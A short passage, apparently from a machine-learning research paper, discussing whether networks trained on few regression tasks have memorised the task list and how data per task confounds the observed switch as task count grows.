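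These results make it more likely that a network at low M has in effect learned the finite list of tasks, rather than just making similar predictions. They don't favour any one explanation of the switch. Data per task, capacity and learning speed could all still be responsible, because each regression run used 38.4 million prompts, which is 4.8 million per task at M = 8 but fewer than 600 at M = 65,536. Applying the method to networks trained with a fixed amount of data per task would show whether the recovered posterior still changes when only the number of tasks does.
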